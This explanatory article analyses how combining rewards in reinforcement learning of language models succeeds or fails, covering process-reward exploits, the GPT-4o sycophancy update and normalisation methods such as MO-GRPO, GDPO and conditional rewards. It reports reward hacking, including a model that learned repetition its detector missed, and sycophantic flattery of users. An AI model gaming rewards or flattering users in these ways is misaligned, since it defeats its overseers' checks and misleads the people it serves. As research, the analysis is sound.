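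Another exploit came from the baseline, an average that the algorithm subtracts to judge whether an answer is better than usual. One version of the algorithm subtracted it once per step, so answers with more steps lost more, even when their total process reward was the same. The model learned to write everything as one very long step. Spreading the baseline over tokens removed this incentive.

Adding the correct-answer reward prevented the empty replies. The model trained on both rewards stayed stable, even though either reward could lead to bad behavior and the process reward had already done so alone. The second reward corrected a fault in the first, which is the opposite of misalignment by composition.

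The accuracy benefit of combining the two rewards is less certain than the reported averages suggest. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues report averages of 49.3 per cent with process rewards, 48.3 with correct-answer rewards and 53.3 with both. But the five scores they list for the process-reward model average 48.3. Almost all of the combination's advantage comes from AMC23, a small competition set, where it scored 82.5 per cent and the other two models scored 60. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three models average 45.4, 45.3 and 46.0 per cent. With two other base models, the combination scored 2.0 and 2.7 points higher than the better single reward. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they exclude the later decline of the process-reward model.

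In the run closest to the NetHack case, the researchers doubled the process rewards and kept the correct-answer reward. From step 361, the model wrote long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. As with the hallucinated Oracle, unwanted behaviour passed the task's own test. When the researchers gave such solutions zero reward, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. They give less detail about what happened at the original weight, so it is unclear whether the doubling was the cause.

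### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

The best-known candidate among chat agents is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had "looked beneficial individually" but might together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

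This closely resembles the definition in the *Motif* paper, but "individually" means something different. In *Motif*, it refers to an agent trained on one reward alone. OpenAI tested changes to an existing training process separately and then combined them, so each change was presumably tested alongside the primary reward signal.

Testing changes to the reward one at a time can mislead. Suppose the existing rewards give an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points towards the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change, so none of the separate tests would show a model that prefers flattery. With all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

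#### How far the resemblance goes

The added signal seems to have been faulty on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or on tests of what users like, will always push a model towards sycophancy. If so, a model trained on the feedback alone would also flatter its users, and the case would not meet the strict definition.

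The mechanism also differs. The NetHack case looks like an unlocked exploit, but OpenAI describes a primary reward that opposed the bad behaviour and lost influence. That is closer to a shifted optimum or to swamping, so changing the reward weights could in principle correct the behaviour.

It is also unclear whether each change was sound on its own. OpenAI's deployment evaluations did not test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI may therefore have judged the changes "beneficial individually" only because it had not measured sycophancy.

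Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI hasn't published the reward signals, their weights, or how it combined them. Its account also includes no ablations (runs that leave out one component at a time). The most useful ablations would train the same model with the primary signal alone, the feedback signal alone, and both, and measure sycophancy each time. Since the update also changed memory and data, further runs would have to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the rewards. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

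### Normalising each reward before adding

Experiments published since then look more closely at how an added reward can weaken another. Many use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how they compare. If an answer's total reward is r, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

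If r is a sum of rewards, the reward that varies most within the group dominates the sum. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The model therefore learns little from the steadier reward, even though both have the same weight in the sum.

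The effect appeared in models trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured the translation's accuracy and the other measured its readability, and the readability reward varied more. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

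Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, both correlations become 0.71. A separate language model judged the overall quality of the translations. It rated the Llama model's translations better than the untrained model's in 35.6 per cent of comparisons after training on the plain sum, and in 68.8 per cent after training with separate normalisation. Training on the plain sum also lowered the accuracy score for two other base models, but the judge still rated their translations better than those of the untrained versions.

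The readability reward was itself faulty because it gave English text a nearly perfect score. A model trained on it alone would very likely have stopped writing Japanese too. As with the process rewards, the sum failed because the sounder reward had too little influence to prevent a known kind of exploit.

#### Rewards that the sum can't tell apart

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found another defect in summing rewards before normalising them. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, so satisfying both requirements counts for no more than satisfying one. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the advantages across the whole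 training batch to keep their size stable.

On a task in which models call software tools, the change raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent over five runs. The share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. When the researchers instead only left out the division by the standard deviation, accuracy was similar, at 29.3 per cent, but the model never learned the format.

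*Two is better than one* (2026) found a similar problem when combining a reward for agreeing with the majority of a model's own answers with one for the model's confidence. When the two rewards were added before normalising, confidence dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell.

Separate normalisation gives trivial differences the same influence as important ones. If one of two answers is correct and the other isn't, correctness contributes −0.71 and 0.71. If their readability scores are 0.70 and 0.71, readability contributes just as much. Normalisation also doesn't fix a faulty reward, and Gao and colleagues' results with normalised process scores suggest that rescaling may do little to stop a persistent exploit.

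Combining rewards can also work better than using each alone. In the image-generation paper *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training on a preference reward made images less faithful to the prompt, and training on a checklist of the prompt's details made them less preferred. Training on both rewards, normalising each separately, improved both measures. The combination avoided the harm that each reward did alone, which is again the opposite of what happened in NetHack.

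### Making one reward depend on the other

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights can protect the more important of two rewards. They trained models to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within the limit. Within about 100 training steps, the models learned to be brief, while their accuracy fell.

Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. The model clearly began to write longer answers again on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. The researchers conclude that a model may optimize the easier reward almost regardless of its weight.

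It worked better to give the length reward only for correct answers:

| Answer | Plain sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer gets as much reward as a long correct one. The condition removes that tie by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

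The results on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version was more accurate than the original model. The condition also made the effects of the weights more predictable, so the number of long answers rose steadily as the length weight was lowered.

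A condition like this suits models that already solve some of the problems. On the oracle task, it would have the same drawback as ICPO's cap, since the agent would get no intrinsic reward before its first success.

### Optimising one reward and constraining another

A designer can also set a limit for one quantity and let the algorithm find the weight that enforces it. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises the task reward on condition that answers stay within an average budget of B tokens. An answer of length L earns

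r − λ·(L − B)/B

where λ is a multiplier that changes during training. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ = 0.4, an answer of 3,000 tokens loses 0.2 points. The multiplier rises while the average answer is too long and falls, though never below zero, when it is short enough. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can spend more tokens on a hard problem and save them on easy ones.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on Atari games, and Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on simulated robots. Both methods also adjust a multiplier, but they use it to protect the task reward from an added reward. Here the goal is to maximise the task reward, and the constraint applies to a side effect.

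*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why such a multiplier can fail to work as intended under GRPO. If the algorithm adds the reward and the penalty before normalising, changing the multiplier also changes the standard deviation used to normalise the sum. Suppose the two are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Raising λ from 1 to 3 then increases the penalty's weight in the advantage only from 0.71 to 0.95, and cuts the task reward's from 0.71 to 0.32. Normalising the two separately and then applying λ has the intended effect of tripling the penalty's weight without changing the task reward's.

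A constraint of this kind needs a quantity that the designer can measure reliably. A program can count tokens exactly, but to keep sycophancy below a limit, OpenAI would first have needed a way to measure it. A model trained against an imperfect measure might learn forms of flattery that the measure doesn't detect.
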